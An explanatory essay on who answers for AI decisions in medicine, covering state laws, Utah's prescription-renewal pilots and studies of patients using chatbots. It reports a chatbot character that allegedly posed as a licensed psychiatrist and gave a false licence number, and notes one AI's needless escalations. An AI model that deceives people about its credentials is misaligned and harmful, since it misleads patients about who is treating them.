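In May 2026, Pennsylvania's board of medicine sued Character Technologies over a chatbot character called Emilie, which the company's site presented as a doctor of psychiatry. According to National Law Review's *'Emilie' Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026), the board alleges that Emilie gave an investigator posing as a patient an invalid Pennsylvania licence number and offered to assess him for depression. Because Emilie had no licence to suspend, the board had to ask a court to order the company to stop.

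The case also shows that the law can hold somebody responsible. A court can fine a company or shut down its product, and some states have passed laws to punish vendors whose chatbots practise medicine. Companies can therefore be disciplined too, so a more plausible argument for requiring a physician is that a sanction against a company falls mainly on people who never met the patient, while a doctor risks her own licence. But suspending a doctor who followed bad software leaves that software running in every other clinic that uses it.

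The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the underlying problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. We normally blame people for what a machine does only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it. This test is fairly easy to apply to an ordinary infusion pump. A nurse is responsible if she sets the wrong rate on a pump that works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if the pump departs from the manual. But if a machine keeps learning while people use it, its behaviour comes to depend on data that neither the manufacturer nor the nurse chose. Neither could have predicted a particular failure, so it seems unfair to blame either of them, which leaves nobody who can fairly be held responsible for the patient's injury.

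Suppose warfarin-dosing software keeps adjusting its model to each clinic's results, and after a year at one clinic it starts raising doses too quickly in very thin patients. No programmer wrote that rule, and the clinic's doctors could not have read about it anywhere.

In medicine the gap is often narrower than this. Before selling many medical AI products, developers lock the model so that it no longer learns, and they can test this fixed version on thousands of cases. They cannot predict which patients it will fail, but they can estimate its error rate, so somebody can answer for the decision to sell it at that rate. A clinic can also answer for its choice to let a model keep learning without monitoring it. Legislators can require a company to pay compensation without proof of fault.

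A patient may want to know why she received a particular dose. Having a physician behind every decision would give her someone who had agreed in advance to answer for it. The Federation of State Medical Boards holds that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

### Laws that require a licensed human

Legislators have begun to write such requirements into law, though so far only for particular kinds of decision. In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which covers psychotherapy. The act bars companies from offering therapy through AI and licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or hold conversations with clients. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling and notes, and may use AI-drafted treatment plans that they review and approve. Each violation can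 bring a fine of up to $10,000.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI decide to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Despite its name, the act lets either a physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues make that decision. Texas passed a similar law in 2025. Insurers there may not use AI to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", and the state insurance department can audit their systems, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

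These insurance laws are aimed at refusals, so legislators in effect sorted decisions by the harm an error could do. A mistaken refusal can deprive a patient of treatment, while a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money. The AMA's June policies go further. Physicians with suitable expertise would review coverage decisions, and insurers would have to disclose the clinical logic behind refusals and submit their tools to regular audits. In an AMA survey cited in Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026), 61% of physicians were concerned that AI was leading insurers to refuse more treatments. That is evidence of distrust, but physicians see only the refusals and usually cannot tell what part AI played in them.

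The law firm Holland & Knight observes in *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) that states are willing to let AI support care, and sometimes deliver it, but expect licensed humans to remain accountable.

### When the doctor takes the blame

Making a doctor answer for a decision does not give her control over it. By Matthias's test, she can fairly take the blame for an error only if she could have foreseen or prevented it. If she could do neither, blaming her is unfair and does not close the responsibility gap.

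The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame in the same way, which protects the technology and the company that built it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Much of the blame fell on them, although years of automation had helped leave them unprepared.

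DiMe's primary care doctor, who signs off on AI recommendations for patients she has mostly not assessed, could easily be in the same position. The FSMB's rules may make her position worse, since she must be ready to justify her choice whether she follows the software or not.

Shefali Patil and colleagues made a related complaint in *Calibrating AI Reliance* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025). Physicians are supposed to trust AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, often with no way to tell whether it is right. They call this a "superhuman dilemma" in the subtitle.

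This expectation is demanding. Suppose dosing software recommends either raising a dose or leaving it alone, and it is wrong in 5% of cases. If the two kinds of mistake do equal harm, overruling it helps only when the chance of error is above 50%, ten times the average, and the doctor has to pick out those cases. The missed antibiotic would be one, but a vague feeling that the dose is a little high probably wouldn't be enough to identify another. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, makes the task harder.

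Defenders of the physician's role point out that doctors already rely on blood tests they did not run. A doctor who acts on a plausible INR is not usually at fault if the laboratory mixed up two samples, because she is responsible only for what she could reasonably have noticed. Hospitals can also help her notice more. The FSMB wants those who choose AI tools to train the physicians who use them and show them reports of how each tool performs. Patil and colleagues likewise argue that organisations should share the burden of learning when to rely on AI. The AMA's standing policy opposes making AI use a condition of payment or licensure, since a doctor who cannot refuse a tool has even less control over it. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on 9 November 2026 the AMA also adopted policy to protect doctors who decline AI advice and to make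 vendors liable for defective products.

These are reasonable answers, but they weaken the original position. If the doctor is responsible only for errors she could have noticed, someone else must be responsible for the rest. A physician may still take part in every decision without standing behind all of it. The profession would have to say who is responsible for the other errors, and whether her signature adds anything when she could not have found the error.

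### Authority "earned through evidence"

The AMA partly answered this question on 13 October 2026, when it published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". In the National Law Review, Aarathi Kallur summarises the framework's four questions for healthcare providers: what the AI does; what evidence shows that it can do it, and what happens if it fails; what it may do, and under whose oversight; and who is responsible for the outcome. Providers should keep reviewing the evidence and the limits of the AI's authority as results come in.

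For warfarin software, a clinic might begin by requiring a clinician to approve every dose. After a year of good results, it could let small changes for stable patients take effect without approval, then require approval again if bleeding increased. The framework also ties each party's accountability to its authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Under this principle, a clinic would have much less reason to blame a doctor for an error she could not have seen.

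The framework is not binding, but it is hard to reconcile with the AMA's June position that AI should assist and never decide. The older policy did leave room for exceptions, and in August the AMA had already written that its aim was "not to preserve every task physicians perform today". That month's proposal for billing codes went further in practice. It would let hospitals charge for AI analyses of scans, laboratory results and heart rhythms produced without a physician's involvement at the point of care, according to National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*. The proposal does not strictly contradict the June policy, because paying for an analysis is different from letting it decide treatment, but it would give hospitals a financial reason to use AI without a physician.

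The AMA is also under pressure from people who expect AI to outperform doctors. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes an August viewpoint in JAMA arguing that AI alone is likely to do better at cognitive medical work than physicians, whether or not they use AI. Two of its authors, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, run a health AI company and a venture capital firm. They also expect physicians to lose skills as AI takes over more of the work, which would leave fewer doctors who meet the AMA's definition of a qualified human.

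For now, there is little evidence to justify giving AI systems clinical authority. In June, a report by the AMA's science council found AI's long-term effect on patient outcomes still undetermined, according to the AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. In November, the AMA took the position that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, as NewsBreak's *AMA targets downcoding, AI licensure; Jacksonville pharmacy owner indicted in $51M fraud* reports. That position is compatible with letting AI earn authority through evidence if physicians and institutions grant the authority, set its limits and remain answerable for granting it.

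On 12 November, the AMA and the FSMB published the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability for AI. The announcement, reposted by cfelixcpa (2026) as *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*, lists modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce among the priorities. In 2024, the FSMB had urged state boards to examine how their laws define the practice of medicine, so that they could keep overseeing those who provide care, "human or otherwise". If boards gained the power to suspend a piece of software in every clinic that used it, the need for someone to discipline would no longer be a strong reason to put a physician behind each decision. The case would then depend much more on whether physicians catch what the software misses.

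## The case for giving proven AI systems authority of their own

If software handles a routine task as well as a doctor does, asking the doctor to approve every case adds cost and delay without making patients safer. Some people would therefore let an AI system act alone once it has matched clinicians on a narrow task, as long as its maker is accountable for the results. The permission would cover only that task, so a system allowed to renew prescriptions for blood pressure tablets would not be allowed to diagnose chest pain.

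The argument is most persuasive where doctors are scarce. Doctronic, a telehealth company with an AI health assistant, relied on it when applying to renew prescriptions in Utah. The company wrote in its application, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, that all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A patient whose prescription has run out may go weeks without tablets while she waits for an appointment. If she would otherwise go untreated, comparing the software with a doctor who is immediately available understates its benefit to her.

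Doctronic also cited an estimate that Americans who do not take their medicines as prescribed cost the health system $100 billion to $300 billion a year. Renewal software could save only part of that, because many people stop taking a drug when it costs too much or makes them feel ill.

Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, compared with the $39 listed in its application for a video visit with one of its doctors. The fee makes commercial sense only if doctors rarely get involved. At the $40 per review in the earlier warfarin example, a doctor's check would cost ten times the fee, so the company has a financial reason to reduce human review as soon as the state allows it.

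Software can also be more consistent than a tired doctor. Before each renewal, Doctronic's system must confirm the drug and dose, ask why the patient takes it and whether it works, and check for side effects, interactions, allergies, new symptoms and overdue laboratory tests. A doctor with forty renewals waiting may skip all of these checks. But software with a flaw will make the same mistake with every similar patient, whereas several doctors would tend to make different mistakes.

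### Eye screening, the older precedent

In April 2018, the US FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that can diagnose diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina that can lead to blindness) on its own. A staff member in a primary care clinic photographs the back of each eye. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in a year, and no clinician has to interpret the photographs.

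The FDA based its decision on a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, which Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018. They compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre that used more detailed images. The software detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. Both figures beat targets the researchers had set in advance.

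A 2024 trial later supported the argument about access. Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye exam during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of the referral group. The trial did not test whether the AI exams prevented vision loss.

Autonomous eye screening is now an established service, and the debate is now about how to pay for it. In July 2026, Medicare's administrators proposed a new payment category called Software as a Medical Service. Retinal AI would be among the first 21 billing codes to move into it in 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

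The precedent supports autonomy for tasks that resemble eye screening. A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist unnecessarily. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually develops slowly and next year's photographs may reveal it. The researchers could also test the software against a good independent standard. Renewing a prescription is different because the patient takes the drug without seeing anyone else, and no reading centre can establish whether she should still be on it.

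### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can suspend a state rule for one company during a supervised trial, known as a regulatory sandbox, but only if the agency that regulates the profession also signs. In October 2025, the office and the state's licensing division agreed not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic's AI when it renews prescriptions. The service went live around the new year.

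A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network, and asks its questions. It can then send her pharmacy a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or escalate the request to one of Doctronic's doctors. It is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer the request to a doctor.

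The original drug list had 192 entries, from vitamins and acetaminophen to antidepressants, contraceptives and diabetes tablets. It excluded controlled substances and did not contain insulin or warfarin. But it included apixaban and rivaroxaban, newer anticoagulants that many patients take instead of warfarin.

Leaving out warfarin avoids having to adjust doses to INR tests, but apixaban has difficulties too. In atrial fibrillation, doctors usually halve the dose once a patient meets two of three conditions: an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kilograms or less, and poor kidney function on a blood test. A thin woman's dose can therefore become too high on her 80th birthday. The system is not allowed to lower the dose, so it has to notice the problem and escalate. It also has to ask about ibuprofen, which is also on the list and adds to the risk of bleeding. Refusing to renew is an unsafe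 default because apixaban wears off within a day or two, leaving her unprotected against a stroke.

The agreement sets out three phases of review. In the first, a physician approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the AI's renewals for the next 1,000 patients go straight to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the third, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

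The first phase originally covered 250 patients across all drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later tightened this rule, so each group of drugs now needs 250 renewals of its own and the office's approval before it can advance. Under the original rule, 250 renewals of cholesterol tablets could have allowed apixaban to advance. The groups are still broad, though. The original list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, so if the state uses those classes, aspirin renewals could count towards the 250 required for apixaban's group. The state also removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

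### The first five months

Utah published results after five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. It escalated the other 28%, and the physician judged 69% of those escalations appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

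| What the AI did | What the physician concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | More information was needed, such as a laboratory result | 65 |
| Escalated | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated | The AI was too cautious | 87 |

If no physician had reviewed the renewals, the 65 patients in the second row would have received their drugs without the extra information. Most would probably have been fine, because a physician who wants a laboratory result doesn't necessarily think the drug is wrong. An earlier status update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page is mildly reassuring. After about three months, the office had heard of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic, in its own analyses, rated the disagreements as posing between no risk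 and "minor-to-moderate" risk.

The 87 patients in the last row had to wait for a doctor they may not have needed. The state welcomed this caution in a new system and saw no need to reduce it quickly.

The agreement lists how often Doctronic matches physicians as a benchmark but sets no figure for it, so it doesn't establish whether 91% is good enough. The state did set figures in later pilots, and 91% would have fallen short of all of them.

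### Whose name is on the bottle

Every renewal carries a physician's name. Utah tells patients in its FAQ that a licensed clinician remains responsible for their care and that its licensing standards for clinicians have not changed. But in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the state's licensing division promised not to enforce its rules on unlawful or unprofessional conduct against clinicians who serve only as the named prescriber for AI renewals and do not deal directly with the patient.

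Once physicians stop approving each case, a patient's bottle could carry the name of a doctor who did not decide to renew the drug and would not normally risk her licence over it. That may be fair to the doctor, who would otherwise be blamed for a decision she never saw, but her name then offers much less protection than a patient would expect. The company answers for the renewal instead. The state can end the company's permission at any time, and an injured patient can still sue.

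In JAMA Health Forum, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, criticised the contract. TechTarget reports that she found it unclear about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients. The agreement preserves patients' existing legal remedies but leaves it to liability law to settle which of them would work against an AI system's maker. It does not require malpractice insurance, but Doctronic bought a policy that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician.

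The state has since dealt with part of Mello's complaint. By late October 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was saying that companies must have insurance or self-insurance for AI errors to take part, and that they may not use their terms of service to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

### The licensing board's demand

In a letter on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. Eleven of its fourteen members signed the letter. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and that it removed the clinician's reassessment from each refill.

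The state refused the next day. Officials gave their reasons in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They said that physicians were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the AI asked about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still worked. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should have deliberated in a public meeting.

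The reply was convincing about the immediate danger, because the AI system is not yet acting alone and a doctor must still approve every renewal. It was less convincing about the later period, when doctors would see only a sample of the renewals. The officials said Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before each new phase, but they did not say what level of safety would be enough.

The board has gained some influence since then. It now has a working group that discusses proposals with the AI office. Nolla Health, a company with a later pilot, met with the board before the state approved Nolla's plan. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the review of Nolla's prescriptions, according to HealthDay (2026).

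### Legion, August AI and Nolla

Legion Health's pilot covers renewals of psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce presents it as a response to a shortage that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate mental health care. The AI may not renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or controlled substances. It must escalate if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human.

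Legion's thresholds are strict. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before anything reaches a pharmacy and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them, which allows four disagreements. The next 1,000 are reviewed afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99%, which allows nine disagreements.

Utah approved three more pilots on 5 October 2026. August AI will renew long-term medicines for stable adults under a phased scheme much like Doctronic's, and Expect Fitness will draw up exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. The third, Nolla, goes further than any of the refill pilots because its software can start a treatment. A patient scans her face with the app and enters her medical history. The software then scores her acne and chooses among eight creams and gels.

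Nolla's review has three stages:

1. Two physicians approve each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy, for the first 100 patients.
2. The AI sends prescriptions directly for the next 400 patients, and physicians review them all weekly.
3. Physicians review at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with its reviewers and no missed "hard stops", the rules that exclude patients such as minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne. A serious injury at any stage would return the pilot to full physician review.

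The AI office has said it becomes less willing to test a use as the potential harm from an error becomes more serious and harder to undo. Nolla's pilot fits that principle well because the creams' side effects are mostly redness, dryness or peeling, and the software may not prescribe isotretinoin, the acne pill that causes birth defects. The app costs about $5 a month and specially mixed medicines about $50, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit. The inclusion of apixaban, a blood thinner, on Doctronic's list seems harder to reconcile with the office's principle.

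| Pilot | What the AI may do | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | Physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July. The first term ended in October, and late that month the state's FAQ still described any continuation as a decision to be made. |
| Legion | Renew some psychiatric drugs | The state still lists it among its refill pilots. |
| August AI | Renew long-term medicines for stable adults | Approved in October. Prescribers must review each refill first. |
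| Nolla | Prescribe and renew acne creams and gels | Open to patients since 5 October, starting with two-physician review. |

More may follow. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Utah's two big health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

### What agreement with a doctor leaves out

Utah decides whether an AI system may advance based mainly on how often physicians agree with it. A high agreement rate does not show that patients do well, though agreement is quick to measure and a system that physicians often overruled would clearly not be ready.

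In the Doctronic pilot, the reviewing physician judged each renewal using information the AI had collected. If the AI never asked an 80-year-old about falls, the physician may not know that she fell twice last month. If the AI and the physician then both approve her apixaban, the state records an agreement. In an independent test, a second clinician would interview the patient without seeing the AI's notes.

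Doctors and software can also agree because they share a bad habit. Many doctors renew prescriptions without reconsidering them, which is what worried the licensing board, and an AI system that copied them perfectly would score 100%. The measure can understate the AI's performance too, because if the AI spots a drug interaction that the physician misses, the disagreement counts against the AI.

An AI system can easily reach a high rate of agreement with physicians when most cases are straightforward. A program that renewed every prescription would have agreed with the physicians in about 74% of Doctronic's cases, assuming they would have renewed all the prescriptions they thought its AI was too cautious about. Doctronic's AI made the choice they preferred, to renew or to escalate, in about 85%. It was doing something useful, but a good part of its agreement came from the fact that most patients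 should keep taking their medicine. Legion's AI handles a narrower group of stable patients, so a program that renewed everything might come much closer to 98%.

Agreement rates also count every disagreement equally, so a needless question about a vitamin lowers the rate as much as a dangerous dose of apixaban.

Doctronic's evidence has similar limits. Its application cites a company study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, although its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Either many of the differing diagnoses called for the same treatment, or the researchers counted matches generously. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from renewing a long-standing prescription. The study is weak support for co-founder Adam Oskowitz's claim, repeated in Becker's Hospital Review, that the AI is "infinitely safer than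 a human doctor".

Utah could test whether patients benefit by randomly offering some of them AI prescription renewals and leaving the rest with the usual process. Researchers could then compare how many days each group went without medicine, how well they controlled their blood pressure and how many were hospitalized. After three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit and had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories.

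### How many safe cases are enough

If 250 patients receive AI renewals and none is harmed, that result rules out only a fairly high rate of harm.

If the true chance of harm per case is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1−p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1−p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1−p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1−p) is very close to −p, so

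p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 250 cases, p is 3/250, or 1.2%. A system that harmed one patient in 100 would still have about an 8% chance of getting through 250 cases without harming anyone.

| Cases with no harm | Highest harm rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

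Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher takes about 30,000 cases with no harm. If one patient were harmed, it would take about 47,000 cases in total.

These figures hold only if someone notices the harm. A patient who bleeds on apixaban goes to a hospital, which may never tell Doctronic. Reviewing 5% to 10% of renewals each month would not reliably find her either, and it would take 300,000 to 600,000 renewals to sample 30,000 cases. Linking the pilot's records to hospital admissions would be a better way to look for injuries.

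Another limitation of the first phase is that physicians stop the renewals they disagree with, so a clean record shows only that the AI and the physician are safe together. To estimate how safe the AI would be alone, the state has to review the recommendations that physicians rejected and judge what would have happened to those patients if the renewals had gone through.

Rules about dangerous cases need even more data, since few patients trigger them. Suppose 10 of Nolla's first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the software catches all 10. It could still miss up to a quarter of such patients in the long run, because a system with that miss rate would catch 10 in a row about 6% of the time.

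Supporters can fairly reply that nobody asks a new doctor to treat 30,000 patients without an injury before practising alone. Doctors harm people too, so the AI should be compared with the care that patients get now. If doctors' renewals harmed one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 harm-free cases would be good evidence that the AI was no worse. Even that test would be hard to pass, because an AI exactly as safe as the doctors would probably harm about three people in that many cases. But it is reasonable to ask for more evidence about the software than about any one doctor, because a careless doctor can injure only her own patients, while an AI system could be renewing prescriptions across several states within a year.

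The number of reviewed cases required should also depend on the drug. For a vitamin or an acne cream, 250 may be more than enough, because even a 1% rate of mild side effects would be tolerable. That is far too few to justify ending routine review for an anticoagulant such as apixaban. The state could end routine review quickly for low-risk drugs and have physicians review thousands more anticoagulant renewals, giving up some savings only on the drugs where a mistake is most likely to kill.

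### Licensing the software

Utah's agreements have a first term of at most 12 months, and the office can grant up to two one-year extensions. If a system performs well throughout, the state will then have to give it some permanent legal status or withdraw it.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah has in effect licensed a machine to practise medicine, whatever officials call it (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The state denies this, saying that each agreement only adjusts how one rule applies to one product. Bressman's description seems fair, though, because the AI is allowed to do something that previously required a licence.

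He does not oppose AI prescribing. In Health Affairs, he called for a licensing framework with common standards for deciding when an AI system is ready to practise. He compared it with the standardisation of medical training, which protected patients from unproven practitioners. Utah now negotiates a separate test with each company, so Legion needed more than 98% agreement while Doctronic's contract set no figure. Common standards would also make it harder for a company to look for the state with the easiest test. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, and Doctronic has held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri.

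Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills draw on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, according to *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a summary of the Associated Press report by the Russian outlet The Insider. A technology investor may have good ideas about regulation, but legislators should check whether the template's requirements for companies are as demanding as Bressman's.

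State licensing would also overlap with the FDA's authority over medical devices. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. If the FDA decided the software was a device, a state licence would not be enough.

A licence for software, unlike a doctor's, would have to account for the company replacing the model behind its service, which it can do overnight. Mello calls a related danger "scope creep", in which a vendor wins acceptance for a tool and then changes it substantially with much less scrutiny. The licence could name the version that passed and the drugs it may renew. A small correction might require only a repeat of the original tests, but after a change of underlying model, a physician would have to approve each renewal again.

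## The case for patients relying on AI directly

People can ask a chatbot about a rash without anyone's permission, whereas Utah had to suspend a rule before software could renew a prescription. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health or wellness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). Supporters of direct use argue that adults are entitled to do this without a clinician, and that many have no better source of advice.

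### Decisions that belong to the patient

An adult capable of deciding for herself can refuse surgery, ignore her doctor's advice about drinking, or wait a month before showing anyone a lump. She can base the decision on whatever she likes, including a library book or her sister's opinion, so it would be odd to stop her from consulting a chatbot.

Before any clinician is involved, every patient also has to decide whether to see one. Even a strict rule that a physician must take responsibility for each clinical decision can't cover that decision. A woman whose knee swells up at midnight has to choose between waiting and going to hospital, whether or not she uses AI. Using it changes only the information she has when she chooses.

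When a choice depends on what the patient can tolerate, as with contraceptives, she can spend an hour asking a chatbot about her options, more time than most clinics could offer.

This argument is about who has the right to decide, so it holds even if the chatbot is mediocre. It is weaker when the advice is false. Someone who stays at home because a chatbot said her chest pain was indigestion has not knowingly accepted the risk of a heart attack. The argument also covers only decisions about her own body. A father asking about his baby's fever is deciding for someone else, and a man with a suspicious cough may infect his colleagues if he goes to work. The argument supports a right to ask about warfarin, but not to buy it without a prescription.

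### What she would do otherwise

Many people who ask a chatbot could not have asked a doctor that day. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine that attributes the growing reliance on chatbots more to failures of access to care than to a liking for the technology. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions* reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, similarly presented the company's own product as a response to problems of access and continuity of care.

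For these people, the fair comparison is with a web search or no advice at all. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes online health information as often fragmented, inconsistent and hard for laypeople to judge, and notes that search results can emphasize severe or unlikely illnesses and make people anxious. A chatbot can combine the information into one answer, tailor it to the details a person provides and respond to follow-up questions.

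Search engines and chatbots overlap as sources of health advice. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* cites a survey of 2,002 American adults in which about a third used language models, the technology behind chatbots, for health questions. Of those users, 62% still usually went to a search engine first. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results, so a person who avoids chatbots may still read AI advice.

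### What the companies offer

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT. It initially excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Users can connect apps such as Apple Health and, in the United States only, their medical records. OpenAI suggests using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan meals and exercise, or compare insurance plans. DHInsights (2026) reports that Anthropic and Amazon also released consumer health tools early in the year.

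OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is meant to support medical care and "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Many people use chatbots for more than that. In the Pew survey, a quarter of American adults used them to work out what was causing their symptoms. OpenAI also says that physicians helped to shape how urgently ChatGPT Health encourages people to see a clinician, which is a larger role than the disclaimer suggests. Advice about urgency isn't a diagnosis, but it may matter most to a person with chest pain.

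The disclaimer leaves the decision to the patient but doesn't make anyone responsible for explaining the advice. Liability law would determine how far it protects the company if an injured user sued.

### The Oxford study

The best evidence on whether chatbots help the public comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised University of Oxford study of large language models (LLMs). Bean, Payne and colleagues published it in Nature Medicine in 2026.

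Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They agreed on the right response to each, choosing from self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

The researchers then recruited 1,298 British adults to play the patient, each in up to two cases. They randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. All participants had to say which service they needed and which conditions had influenced their choice. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group.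 They also gave the full text of each case directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
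| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

According to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, the control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases. People using chatbots did clearly worse and were less likely to name the more dangerous possibilities.

The chatbot groups and the control group did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

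On their group's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment than with chatbots. That conclusion is fair for identifying the illness. But chatbot users and the control group did about equally badly at deciding where to seek care, which affects a patient's safety more directly. A supporter of direct use can point out that nobody proposes to ban web searches. Still, equal results are disappointing if the reason for using chatbots is that they improve on searching.

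People may also question a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up case, as Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating AI at Stanford, pointed out in CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. The study's participants received £2.25 and had to send the chatbot only one message per case, so some may have put in little effort. But they had a written list of symptoms, while a frightened patient has to notice and remember her own.

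### How the right answer gets lost

Averaged over the three models, the share of cases in which a relevant condition is mentioned falls by about 26 percentage points between the model working alone and the conversation. It falls by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer, so the larger loss comes after the chatbot has mentioned a relevant condition.

Some of the earlier loss happens because people leave out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. One participant playing a patient with gallstones never described where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked about all three, because patients often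 don't know which details matter.

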